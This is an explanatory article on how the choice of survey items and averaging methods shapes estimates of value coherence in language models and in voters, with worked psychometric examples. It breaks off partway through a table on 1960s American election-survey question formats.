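# How the choice of questions affects measures of value coherence in language models

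## What value coherence means and how it is measured

Value coherence is the degree to which a respondent's answers or choices follow from a stable, organised set of values. Political scientists have argued for decades about value coherence in voters, and researchers have more recently begun to study it in large language models. They usually ask a model many attitude questions and check how consistent the answers are with each other. The result depends on both the model and the choice of questions, and sometimes mostly on the questions.

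Suppose a model's answers to four questions favour higher taxes on large incomes, legal abortion, more immigration and a smaller police budget. These positions often go together in American politics, so a single outlook may lie behind all four answers. The model could also give the same answers because it picked up four separate habits from its training text, or because each question was worded in a way that encouraged a yes.

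### Constraint

The standard definition in this area comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), an essay on how the political opinions of ordinary Americans fit together. Converse used the word "constraint" for whatever binds the parts of a belief system, and defined it in two ways. Static constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. In his example, a person who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension, is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalising industries, federal aid to education and a steeply progressive income tax. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change of mind on one point would require some compensating change elsewhere.

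Most research uses the static sense of constraint, because a single survey is enough to estimate it. In this sense, constraint is the degree to which a respondent's position on one issue predicts its positions on others. Constraint is one measure of value coherence, which is a broader claim about where those positions come from.

Converse thought that very little constraint was logical. Some is, since nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once. But he thought that mostly a few people assemble opinions into packages and everyone else learns "what goes with what", often without learning why. For example, the Shakers, an American sect who dressed plainly, surprised visitors who knew the Amish by embracing labour-saving machines. Logic doesn't determine whether a plain way of life should go with accepting or rejecting such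 machines. It can therefore be possible to predict one opinion from another even when the respondent hasn't reasoned from any value, and a system trained on huge amounts of political text has had ample opportunity to learn the packages.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Researchers estimate constraint with tools from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. The basic unit of psychometrics is the item, a single question or statement used to measure a respondent's attitudes or values. An example is "Taxes on high incomes should go up", with five possible answers from strongly disagree to strongly agree.

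A correlation describes how closely the answers to two items move together across respondents. It ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relation. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, gave 64 statements to 376 American adults. Agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society, though the two topics have no obvious connection. A questionnaire usually contains many pairs of items, and researchers often average their correlations into one figure, the mean inter-item correlation. Converse also averaged his coefficients, but he conceded in a note that the average has little statistical interpretation and offered it as a crude summary of a larger table.

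An item's loading is how strongly it reflects the attitude behind it. A statement about top tax rates probably has a high loading on general economic outlook, while a statement about the tax office's opening hours has a low one, which makes it a weak item.

A reverse-keyed item is one for which agreement indicates less of the trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives two items from a neuroticism scale: "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". Researchers flip the scores on reverse-keyed items so that a high number always means more neuroticism. Strong agreement with both statements is better evidence of a habit of agreeing than of how much someone worries. That habit is a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's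 content.

Reliability and validity describe the quality of a whole score. Reliability is the share of the score's variation that is systematic rather than random error. A scale has low reliability if it places a voter on the left in March and on the right in April when the voter's views haven't changed. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) estimates reliability from the correlation between two answers by the same respondent to the same item. Validity is whether the score reflects the attitude or value that researchers say it measures. A questionnaire about taxes that mainly measures a habit of agreeing with statements can have excellent reliability and no validity, because the habit is as stable as a conviction would be.

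Language models raise a further concern about validity. In psychology, a "construct" is an attribute such as a trait or a value. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of this kind of testing, use the word to mean only a systematic pattern in a model's responses. They leave open whether a construct such as "values" means the same thing in a model as in a person. A test that has been validated on people therefore has to be validated again on models.

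### Three claims under one name

Writers on the subject use "coherence" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Constraint describes a group of respondents. *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?* (Mongrain and Walgrave, 2026), a study of Belgian voters and party leaders, treats constraint as present when a left position on issue A systematically accompanies a left position on issue B. In *Issue Voting, Cognitive Processes, and Rational Choice*, a memo on the design of American election surveys, Rapoport (1978) objected that such correlations describe the consistency of the electorate as a whole and do not show how constrained a particular voter is. He proposed asking each person which values a policy would help or harm, and then checking whether that person's attitudes follow from the answers. Each respondent could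 then have a separate score.

A second claim is that one respondent's answers all lean the same way. Testing this requires only one respondent and a prior decision about which answers count as left and which as right. An average score near the middle of the scale can hide strong positions on opposite sides. Coppock and Green (2022) repeat an observation from earlier work that citizens who are centrist on average tend to support many policies that are not moderate.

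The third claim concerns choices between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) calls preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the respondent prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a respondent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Each question presents two states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the model must pick one.

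A population or a model can easily satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose half of a population wants higher taxes and a ban on abortion, while the other half wants lower taxes and legal abortion. Constraint is perfect because the tax answer always predicts the abortion answer, yet nobody leans left or right on both issues. (Converse compared levels of constraint by the size of the coefficients and disregarded their sign, so these people would score as high as pure partisans on his measure.) Similarly, if the model with four left-wing answers were asked which reform it would rather see enacted, it might choose the tax reform over the police reform, the police reform over the immigration reform, and the immigration reform over the tax reform. Its preferences would then form a cycle even though its answers all lean left.

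A model's preferences can be free of cycles and still reflect something few people would call a value. For example, a model that always picks the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet has complete and transitive preferences. A utility function, a set of numbers that ranks every outcome, could represent them. A researcher who finds transitive choices therefore still has to find out what the ranking is based on.

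### What counts as a respondent

Researchers can compute a correlation between two items only if the answers to each item vary. In a survey of people, answers vary because people disagree. A single language model set to always choose the most probable answer gives one fixed answer per item, which produces only one row of data, too little to compute a correlation. Researchers therefore have to introduce variation, and the source they choose determines what the correlation measures.

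One solution is to treat each model as a respondent. Meyer and colleagues gave questionnaires and choice tasks to 56 models. They counted different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents, reasoning that these are distinct trained systems, but left open what a "model individual" is. Five of the 56 returned the same number for every item on a 300-item personality inventory. The correlations show whether models that differ on one item also differ on another. Rapoport's objection applies here with some force, because these correlations describe the population of models and do not show how well organised any one of them is. If all 56 models shared one firm outlook, the correlations would not detect it, because they depend on differences between respondents.

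Other researchers create simulated respondents by telling a model to answer as a person with a given description, such as a 45-year-old White man who is a strong Republican. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, did this with 28 models and 52 attitude items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They measured constraint partly by the first-component share, the share of variance across all items that the single best summary dimension captures. The answers vary because the researchers wrote different descriptions, so high constraint reflects which opinions the model attributes to which kinds of people. Barrie and Cerina, like Bang and colleagues, found that opinions were more tightly linked in simulated people than in real ones, which suggests that the models oversimplify the public. These results give little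 evidence of what a model would favour when nobody assigns it a character.

Sampling one model repeatedly does not normally show whether its answers to different items are related. With some randomness in its settings, a model may agree with an item in seven runs out of ten, but each query normally starts a fresh conversation. Nothing connects the tax answer in run five with the abortion answer in run five, so the correlation between them will be near zero however firm the model's outlook is. Putting all the items into one conversation connects the answers, but the model may then just follow the pattern of its earlier ones. Repeated samples suit the third meaning of coherence better. Mazeika and colleagues sample each pair of outcomes several times, swapping the order of the two options, to estimate the probability that a model picks one over the other. They can then use those probabilities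 to look for cycles within a single model.

The last option is to retrain a model to change its position on one issue, such as taxes, and then check whether its position on another, such as policing, also changes. This comes closest to Converse's dynamic sense of constraint, and it allows an experiment that no one can run on voters. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a citizen assembly and found reduced political bias in scenarios outside the training data as well. However, a change on the second issue could mean that the two positions depend on a common value, or only that the training examples shared vocabulary with the test items.

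### Two ways to be wrong

A study's items can mislead in opposite directions, whichever respondents it uses. A researcher may find no structure because the items are poor. Vague or weak items measure the underlying attitude poorly, and respondents who do not understand a question answer it more or less at random, which, as Bang and colleagues note, pulls every correlation toward zero. A bad mix of items can also hide structure. Mongrain and Walgrave cite research in which many Americans hold consistent views on economic issues and consistent views on social issues, but the two sets of views do not fit a single left-right scale. Averaging over all pairs of items would make these people look inconsistent.

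The opposite mistake is to attribute to respondents structure that the items created. If agreement is the left-wing answer to every item, a respondent who agrees with everything looks like a committed leftist, and a group whose members differ only in their readiness to agree will show high correlations among all the items. Meyer and colleagues found that the consistency of their 56 models depended almost entirely on whether an instrument balanced its items to offset this readiness to agree. Shared wording can also make items correlate. Ma and Powell found that it modestly biased OpenAI's GPT-4o when they used the model to estimate which human attitudes go together.

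Both mistakes can occur in the same questionnaire and partly cancel, so a middling average doesn't rule out either one. Mongrain and Walgrave write of the choice of issues that "what goes in determines what comes out," and they guarded against this by repeating their analysis on twelve separate sets of policy statements. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on how high correlations must be to count as evidence of an ideology. Mongrain and Walgrave used party leaders' answers to the same statements as their benchmark.

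Value coherence matters in language models because it could help developers predict behavior. Mazeika and colleagues claim that the preferences they measured form a value system that guides a model's actions. If that is right, a developer could use a few hundred well-chosen questions to predict how a model will act in untested situations, and a bad value would be dangerous well beyond the topic where it was found. If the choice of questions created the pattern, those predictions will fail when the format changes, for example from a choice between A and B to a long task with tools. Missing real coherence also causes problems, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a model's positions are unconnected will correct them one at a time and have no reason to check how each correction affects the rest.

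## How weak items and averaging change the estimate

A researcher's choice of items can raise or lower the mean inter-item correlation even when the respondents stay the same. This is easiest to see with invented respondents whose attitudes are known, because any change in the estimate must then come from the items.

### One attitude, measured well and badly

Suppose a single attitude, say a general left-right outlook, lies behind every answer. Each answer then has two parts: the outlook multiplied by the item's loading, and a remainder that belongs to that item alone. Researchers usually standardise the answers first, which means rescaling each item to an average of zero and a variance of one. The answer to item 1 is then

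x₁ = λ₁t + e₁

where t is the outlook (also standardised), λ₁ is the loading and e₁ is the remainder. The model assumes that the remainders have nothing to do with the outlook or with each other.

The correlation between two standardised items is the average, across respondents, of one answer times the other. Multiplying x₁ by x₂ gives four terms. Three of them contain a remainder and average out to zero. The fourth is λ₁λ₂t², and since t² averages to one, the correlation is just the product of the loadings:

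r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

The table of correlations therefore looks like a multiplication table, as the textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* points out. Another chapter, *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, gives an example of four items with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The two best items correlate at 0.72 and the two worst at 0.42, although all four measure the same attitude.

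If four items each load 0.8, all six pairs correlate at 0.64, so the mean correlation is 0.64. Adding four items that load only 0.2, such as vague questions or questions about the tax office's opening hours, brings the number of pairs to 28. Six pairs join two strong items and correlate at 0.64, sixteen join a strong item to a weak one and correlate at 0.16, and six join two weak items and correlate at 0.04. The mean falls to 0.24, even though the respondents' outlook and their answers to the original four questions haven't changed.

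Mixed pairs, which contain one weak item and one good one, cause most of the distortion in the estimate because there are so many of them. Each weak item forms a pair with every good item in the questionnaire, so a few carelessly chosen additions can outweigh the good items in the average.

A mean of 0.24 is within the range that people who build personality scales usually accept, about 0.15 to 0.50, with the low end for broad traits. A general political outlook is very broad, so we should expect a low mean even from respondents who have such an outlook.

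### Different structures with the same average

Suppose instead that four items concern taxes and four concern abortion, and that the two attitudes are unrelated. The items are decent measures of their own topics, with within-topic correlations of 0.55, which correspond to loadings of about 0.74. Of the 28 pairs of items, 12 fall within a topic and 16 run between topics, where the correlation is zero. The mean correlation is 12 × 0.55 divided by 28, which is 0.24 again.

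So a mean of 0.24 could come from one attitude measured with many bad questions, or from two unrelated attitudes measured with good questions. These are nearly opposite findings for a study of value coherence, and we can't tell from the average which is right.

Psychometricians have long known that tests with the same average correlation between items can have different structures. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, compared two four-item tests with a mean correlation of 0.30. In one, all the items correlate with each other at 0.30. In the other, the items form two pairs, with correlations of 0.70 within each pair and 0.10 between items from different pairs. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* describes four six-item sets, all with a mean correlation of 0.30, that range from measuring a single attitude to measuring two unrelated ones. The share of variance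 in the total score that comes from something common to all the items is 0.72 for the single-attitude set and zero for the set with two unrelated attitudes.

Cortina recommended looking at how much the correlations vary around their mean, since a wide spread is a sign of more than one dimension. That works in his example, where the alternative is a set of equally good items, but it doesn't work well here because mixing strong and weak items also spreads the correlations out. The standard deviation of the 28 correlations is 0.22 in the set with weak items and 0.27 in the set with two topics.

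The pattern of the correlations is more informative. If a single attitude explains the answers, certain products of correlations have to match. For two strong items, a and b, and two weak ones, c and d, the correlation of a with b times that of c with d is 0.64 × 0.04, or 0.026. The correlation of a with c times that of b with d is 0.16 × 0.16, also 0.026. If a and b are instead the tax items and c and d the abortion items, the two products are 0.30 and zero, so a single attitude can't explain the answers.

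Even this check can fail if respondents don't all answer the same questions. *Heterogeneous item populations across individuals* (2021) shows that when each person gets a random selection from a mixed pool, substantial and equal correlations need not indicate one common factor. For example, if a computer fills every slot in each respondent's questionnaire with a randomly chosen tax or abortion item, any two slots will hold the same topic for about half of the respondents. Every pair of slots then correlates at about 0.28, half the correlation of 0.55 between items on the same topic, and the table looks exactly as it would if a single attitude determined the answers.

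### Random error between two issues

Constraint is usually about the link between different issues, such as taxes and abortion, and here random error lowers the estimate in a way that a formula describes exactly. In the one-attitude model, the systematic part of an item has a variance of λ², so the item's reliability is its loading squared. An item that loads 0.55 has a reliability of about 0.3. For any two measures x and y,

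observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect in 1904, and Schmidt and Hunter (1999) call the equation for it the attenuation formula. When both items measure the same attitude, their true correlation is one, and the formula reduces to the product of their loadings.

Suppose people's real positions on taxes and abortion correlate at 0.6, a strong link by the standards of survey research. If a questionnaire has one item on each issue, and each item has a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Most readers would conclude from 0.18 that the two issues are barely related.

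A reliability of 0.3 is low but not absurd. In *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, a set of slides on American election surveys, Ansolabehere estimates that random error makes up roughly half of the variation in issue and economy items. At a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between two such items appears as 0.30. He estimates that error makes up only about a seventh of the variation in party identification, the party people say they belong to. Party identification will therefore correlate more strongly with any given issue than another issue does, even if the underlying links are equally strong.

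Attenuation can also put pairs of items in the wrong order. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* includes a simulated data set in which two items measure the same thing but correlate at only 0.20, because their loadings are 0.5 and 0.4. Two other items, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6, measure different things that correlate at about 0.71, and the items themselves correlate at 0.38. Someone relying on the raw correlations would wrongly conclude that the second pair measures more similar things than the first.

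Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) measures constraint as the correlation, within a country, between respondents' positions on two political dimensions. Among the countries it classifies as coherent, the median correlation is 0.13 for the third of respondents who are least interested in politics, 0.21 for the middle third and 0.36 for the most interested. The correlations alone can't show whether interested people have better organised opinions or whether their positions are just measured more reliably. A true correlation of 0.6 in all three groups would produce the same numbers if the reliability of the positions rose from about 0.22 to 0.35 to 0.60 as interest increased. Comparisons between people and language models have this problem too, since a model that answers with very little randomness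 will look more constrained than a person whose underlying opinions are just as strongly linked.

### Averaging answers and averaging correlations

The usual remedy for random error is to ask several questions about each issue and average the answers. A simple model that Ansolabehere uses shows why this works. Call the variance of the real attitude V and the variance of the random error U. The reliability of one item is V/(V + U). Averaging k items leaves V alone but divides the error variance by k, because independent errors partly cancel, so the reliability of the average is V/(V + U/k). If r is the reliability of a single item, the same expression becomes

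reliability of k items = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes that the items are equally good and measure the same attitude. For eight items with a reliability of 0.3 each, it gives a scale reliability of 2.4/3.1, or 0.77. The attenuation formula then gives an observed correlation of 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.46 between an eight-item tax scale and an eight-item abortion scale, compared with 0.18 between single items.

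| Items per issue | Reliability of each scale | Observed correlation (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

To benefit fully from the extra items, the researcher has to average the answers on each topic before computing any correlation. Suppose the researcher instead correlates each of eight tax items with each of eight abortion items and averages the 64 results. Each correlation is 0.18, apart from sampling error, so the average is also about 0.18. The extra items make this estimate of the attenuated correlation more precise but don't bring it closer to 0.6.

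The order of these two steps explains a good deal of the disagreement about how coherent people are. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many survey items on the same broad issue and found that voters whom earlier researchers had described as incoherent had well-structured, stable preferences.

Suppose a researcher pools all sixteen items and reports one mean inter-item correlation. The 56 pairs within an issue correlate at 0.30 and the 64 pairs between issues at 0.18, so the mean over all 120 pairs is 0.24. This is the third example to produce that figure, here with respondents who have two closely related attitudes and items that are all mediocre.

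Averaging answers removes only error that is independent from item to item. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* describes students who flip a coin before reporting their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. The average of ten such reports is usually close to the truth. If the coin always came up heads, the average would be a year too high, however many reports it included. A habit of agreeing with every statement causes the same kind of error when agreement with each item moves the score in the same direction. Adding items then makes the questionnaire a more reliable measure of that habit.

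### High alpha with a low mean correlation

Many studies report Cronbach's alpha instead of the mean correlation. For standardised items, alpha is the Spearman-Brown formula with the mean inter-item correlation, r̄, in place of the single-item reliability:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Alpha estimates how closely the total score on these k items would agree with the total on another k items from the same pool. This is useful to know, but alpha depends heavily on the number of items, which is unrelated to how organised anyone's values are. Forty items with a mean correlation of 0.16 have an alpha of 0.88. Cortina calculates that an alpha of 0.80 requires a mean correlation of 0.57 with three items but only 0.28 with ten, and notes that almost any 40 items will have a large alpha simply because there are 40 of them.

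Alpha also does not distinguish one attitude from several. The eight items on one attitude, half of them weak, and the eight items on two unrelated topics both have an alpha of 0.71, just above the 0.70 that researchers often treat as adequate. In a longer questionnaire, alpha can be this high even when each topic is measured quite poorly. Cortina gives an alpha of 0.75 for 18 items split evenly between two unrelated dimensions, where the correlations are 0.30 within each dimension and average only 0.14 over all pairs.

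The same thing happens with real data. Panayides (2013), in *Coefficient Alpha*, found that educational tests covering several dimensions had high alphas once they had enough items. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* deliberately combines five questions about agreeableness with five about conscientiousness, which psychologists regard as separate traits. The resulting scale has an alpha of 0.72, but only about 36% of the variance in its total score comes from what all ten items share.

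An alpha of 0.88 for a model's answers means that the total score is repeatable across similar sets of items. It doesn't establish that the total is a sensible summary of the answers. Readers should at least remove the effect of the number of items by using it and alpha to calculate the mean correlation between items.

### Signs that cancel, and absolute values that don't

The arithmetic so far assumes that every item is keyed in the same direction. If some items are reverse-keyed and the researcher forgets to flip them, strong correlations of opposite sign cancel in the average. For example, if eight items load 0.8 and four of them are left unflipped, twelve pairs correlate at +0.64 and sixteen at −0.64, giving a mean of −0.09. This makes the answers look nearly unrelated, even though the respondents are just as consistent as before.

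In an ability test, the direction of each item is clear because a right answer always counts in favour. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They prove that if the total score captures everything the questions reveal about a model's ability, no two questions should correlate negatively, so they treat negative correlations as a sign that a question may be faulty. Attitude items have no right answer, so the researcher has to decide which response counts as high, and for some issues this is difficult. Support for free trade, for example, has belonged to the left in some countries and periods and to the right in others, so a negative correlation may reflect a scoring mistake or a real feature of the respondents.

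One option is to ignore the signs and average the sizes of the correlations, as Converse did. *Using the average correlation to evaluate Cronbach's alpha and alternatives*, a statistics wiki page from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, also describes alpha in terms of absolute correlations. In its example, people in a mock trial judged the defendant's verdict, sentence, responsibility and innocence. Taking absolute values makes sense in that case because we would expect innocence to correlate negatively with the other three.

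The trouble is that an absolute value can't be negative, so chance can only push the average up. When two items are truly unrelated, the correlation in a sample of n respondents scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). With 30 respondents that is 0.19. The average distance from zero is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, so unrelated items will show a mean absolute correlation of about 0.15. With ten respondents the figure is 0.27, and with 56, the number of models that Meyer and colleagues tested, it is 0.11. Adding more items doesn't reduce it at all. (The ordinary signed mean doesn't have this problem, because chance correlations above and below zero average out.)

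Surveys of people usually have enough respondents to make chance correlations negligible. The study of 141 countries computes a correlation only where at least 200 people have scores on both dimensions, which keeps the mean absolute correlation expected by chance below 0.06. Studies of language models often have far fewer respondents, so a mean absolute correlation of 0.2 across 30 models would be mostly noise.

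Flipping items until the correlations are positive has a milder version of the same flaw, since the signs are chosen using chance patterns in the data. It is safer to fix the direction of each item in advance. If that isn't possible, the signs can be chosen using half of the respondents and the estimate made using the other half. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* uses this kind of split for a related problem. The study classifies countries by their overall constraint and then compares constraint between interested and uninterested citizens. Because the overall figure is a blend of the figures being compared, the study classifies each country on a random half of its respondents, makes the comparison on the other half, and repeats the procedure over 25 random splits.

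### Repeated questions and one-sided questions

Near-paraphrases raise the mean correlation between items. If eight distinct items each load 0.4 on a common outlook, every pair correlates at 0.16. Suppose a researcher then replaces three of them with rewordings of a fourth, such as "Taxes on high incomes should go up" and "High earners should pay more tax". If the four versions correlate with each other at 0.9 and all other pairs stay at 0.16, the mean doubles to 0.32 and alpha rises from 0.60 to 0.79. The increase shows only that respondents give similar answers to the same question.

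In the model, the remainders of the four tax items are no longer independent, because they all contain whatever is peculiar to that one question. The attenuation and Spearman-Brown formulas then count this shared peculiarity as part of the attitude. The standard advice for raising reliability is to ask more questions on each issue, which makes paraphrases more likely. Eight questions on taxes should therefore cover eight different tax policies, or at least different aspects of one.

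Items on which nearly everyone agrees lower the mean correlation between items. Suppose that two items have yes/no answers, and that half of the respondents say yes to item A and 90% say yes to item B. The covariance of the two items, which is the unstandardised version of their correlation, is the share of respondents who say yes to both minus the product of the two separate shares. At most 50% can say yes to both, because only 50% say yes to A, so the covariance is at most 0.50 − (0.50 × 0.90) = 0.05. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.5 and 0.3, gives a maximum correlation of 0.33.

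Respondents reach that ceiling only when their answers are perfectly consistent, meaning that everyone who accepts the harder statement also accepts the easier one. A correlation of 0.33 is the best result these two items can produce, so a researcher who reads it as moderate is mistaken. If 90% say yes to one item and only 10% to the other, the ceiling is 0.11. The limit comes from the mismatch between the splits, so two items that 90% of respondents accept can still correlate perfectly. Five-point scales reduce the effect but don't remove it.

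If every respondent gives the same answer to a question, the answers have no variance and researchers have to drop the question. The mean then describes only the questions on which respondents disagreed, so a value that developers trained into every model would contribute nothing to it.

Truong and colleagues avoid the ceiling by using the tetrachoric correlation. This statistic treats each yes or no as showing whether a hidden continuous quantity has crossed a threshold. It estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities behind two items, assuming that they follow a joint bell curve. It also corrects for the information lost when answers are limited to yes or no, which affects even evenly split items. If the four good items with correlations of 0.64 allowed only yes or no, with half of the respondents on each side, the ordinary correlations would drop to about 0.44. However, the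 assumption about the hidden quantities is difficult to check when the respondents are a few dozen models.

### The first-component share

Some researchers report the first-component share instead of averaging correlations, as Barrie and Cerina did for simulated respondents. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised items that varies most across respondents, with weights whose squares add up to one. Its share of the total variance is its variance divided by the number of items. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and its share is calculated the same way.

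When all pairs of k items have the same positive correlation r̄, the first-component share is r̄ + (1 − r̄)/k. Unrelated items still produce a share of 1/k, which is 12.5% for eight items, and sampling error raises that to roughly a quarter with 30 respondents. For a fixed mean correlation, the share falls as the questionnaire gets longer, whereas alpha rises. At a mean of 0.24, going from 8 items to 52 lowers the share from about 34% to 25% and raises alpha from 0.72 to 0.94. Two studies could therefore rank the same questionnaires in opposite orders if one reports the first-component share and the other reports alpha.

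Here are the invented item sets again, with both components:

| Item set | Mean correlation | Alpha | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four items loading 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 73% | 9% |
| The same four plus four loading 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 39% | 12% |
| Two unrelated topics, four items each | 0.24 | 0.71 | 33% | 33% |
| Eight items loading 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 27% | 11% |
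| The same, with four versions of one question | 0.32 | 0.79 | 48% | 16% |
| Perfectly consistent yes/no answers, four items split 50/50 and four 90/10 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 67% | 33% |

One clear advantage of the first-component share is that unflipped items don't affect it, because negative weights flip them automatically. It has most of the other faults, though. Weak items cut it from 73% to 39%. Paraphrases raise it from 27% to 48% and turn the component into little more than a score on the repeated question. A shared habit of agreeing can produce a large first component as easily as a shared value can.

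The first component's share barely distinguishes one badly measured attitude (39%) from two unrelated ones (33%). The second component does distinguish them, because it is small when there is one attitude and as large as the first when there are two. Cortina therefore advised researchers to run a components analysis before interpreting alpha. He added that a single component can emerge even from items that correlate at only 0.10, so finding just one is little evidence that it is strong.

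The last row of the table shows the risk of relying too much on the second component. Those respondents are perfectly consistent, and one ordering from left to right explains every answer they give. Yet a third of the variance falls on a second component, because the evenly split items correlate better with each other than with the lopsided ones. Someone who looked only at the component shares could easily report two dimensions of value where the respondents have one. These "dimensions" would sort the items by how popular they are.

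## Surveys of people: incoherent opinions or poor questions

Since Converse's 1964 essay, political scientists have argued about whether low correlations between survey answers show that the public lacks organised opinions or that surveys measure those opinions badly. Much of the argument depends on a few questions in American election surveys.

### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse compared candidates for the US Congress with a cross-section of the public. Both groups answered questions about four domestic issues (federal aid to education, guaranteed employment, fair treatment of black Americans in jobs and housing, and the government's role in housing and electric power) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military commitments abroad and isolationism). He measured the link between each pair of answers with gamma, which runs from −1 to +1 like a correlation, and averaged the absolute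 values.

| Average link | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The public's opinions on domestic issues were less closely linked to each other than the candidates' opinions on domestic issues were to their opinions on foreign policy. Converse inferred that the belief systems familiar to politicians fade quickly as one moves towards people with less political information.

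The figure of 0.11 between domestic and foreign issues may overstate the coherence of the public's opinions, because Converse ignored the signs of the coefficients. For example, candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to be internationalists, while members of the public who favoured it leaned slightly towards isolationism. With their signs kept, the twelve domestic-foreign coefficients average 0.24 for the candidates and only 0.02 for the public.

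The domestic comparison depends more on a single question. The question about housing and electric power had coefficients of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.08 with the other three domestic questions among the public, and 0.59, 0.61 and 0.47 among candidates. Without that question, the domestic averages become 0.50 for candidates and 0.36 for the public, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.14.

This shows how much of a famous result can depend on a single weak item. It doesn't make 0.14 the better estimate, since dropping an item after seeing its correlations is an easy way to get a preferred answer. The table also leaves two explanations open. A critic of the survey would say that ordinary people found the question obscure. Converse could reply that this was his point, because candidates knew which side of politics favoured public power and voters didn't.

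### Unstable answers

Converse also had evidence from people who were interviewed repeatedly between 1956 and 1960. Many changed their answers, and he suspected that some were choosing almost at random. As Zaller and Feldman (1992) recount, he concluded that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians had fought over for years.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same research. His model of survey responses allows for vague questions and answer categories. When he estimated the error this vagueness causes and applied the estimates to the earlier findings, he found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions.

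Under certain assumptions, three interviews are enough to separate measurement error from real changes of mind. Suppose an item has a reliability of 0.45, and people's real positions correlate at 0.9 from one interview to the next. Their answers will then correlate at 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41, between neighbouring interviews, and at 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.36, between the first and third. Real change accumulates over time but random error doesn't, so the ratio of the second figure to the first gives the stability of 0.9, and dividing 0.41 by 0.9 gives the reliability. With only two interviews, a correlation of 0.41 could equally come from perfectly measured opinions that change a great deal.

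This calculation measures how much of the variation is random but doesn't identify where the randomness comes from. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), object that such models count noise from any source as measurement error. A person who invents an answer on the spot produces the same kind of noise as a person with a firm view who misreads the question. Zaller and Feldman offered a third explanation, that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever ones come to mind.

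Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by comparing people who know a lot about politics with people who know little. Vague questions should make both groups' answers about equally unstable, whereas missing opinions should mostly affect the uninformed. Achen and several later researchers found little difference between the groups, but others found that informed people gave more stable answers. Politicians also give much more stable answers than the public to identical questions, which is hard to explain by the wording.

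### The jump in 1964

If poor questions hide structure, changing the questions should change how much constraint researchers find. *The Unchanging American Voter* (Smith, 1989) describes in detail an accidental test of this in American election surveys.

In 1974 Nie and Andersen reported that the links between Americans' issue positions had become much stronger between 1960 and 1964, and had mostly stayed strong through 1972. In 1973 Bennett had found average gammas of 0.54 in 1964 and 0.51 in 1968 among four questions on social welfare and the size of government. These were as high as Converse's figure for congressional candidates in 1958, so the public's positions seemed to have become as closely linked as the candidates' had been six years earlier.

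Researchers had trouble explaining how people's opinions had become more consistent. Better-educated people were no more consistent than others in Bennett's data, so rising education was an unlikely explanation. Nie and Andersen thought the turbulent politics of the 1960s had made people more attentive, but interest in elections hadn't risen between 1960 and 1964.

The questions had changed, though. Until 1960 the surveys presented one position and asked people whether they agreed, for example that the government ought to make sure everyone who wants a job can find one. From 1964 they presented two positions, such as a government guarantee of jobs and letting each person get ahead alone, and asked people to choose. The share taking the more liberal side changed drastically on three of five issues:

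| Issue | 1956, agree or disagree | 1964, choice of two positions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal aid to schools | 74% | 38% |
| Fair treatment of black Americans | 70% | 45% |
| Guaranteed jobs | 63% | 36% |
| Medical care | 61% | 59% |
| School integration | 44% | 48% |

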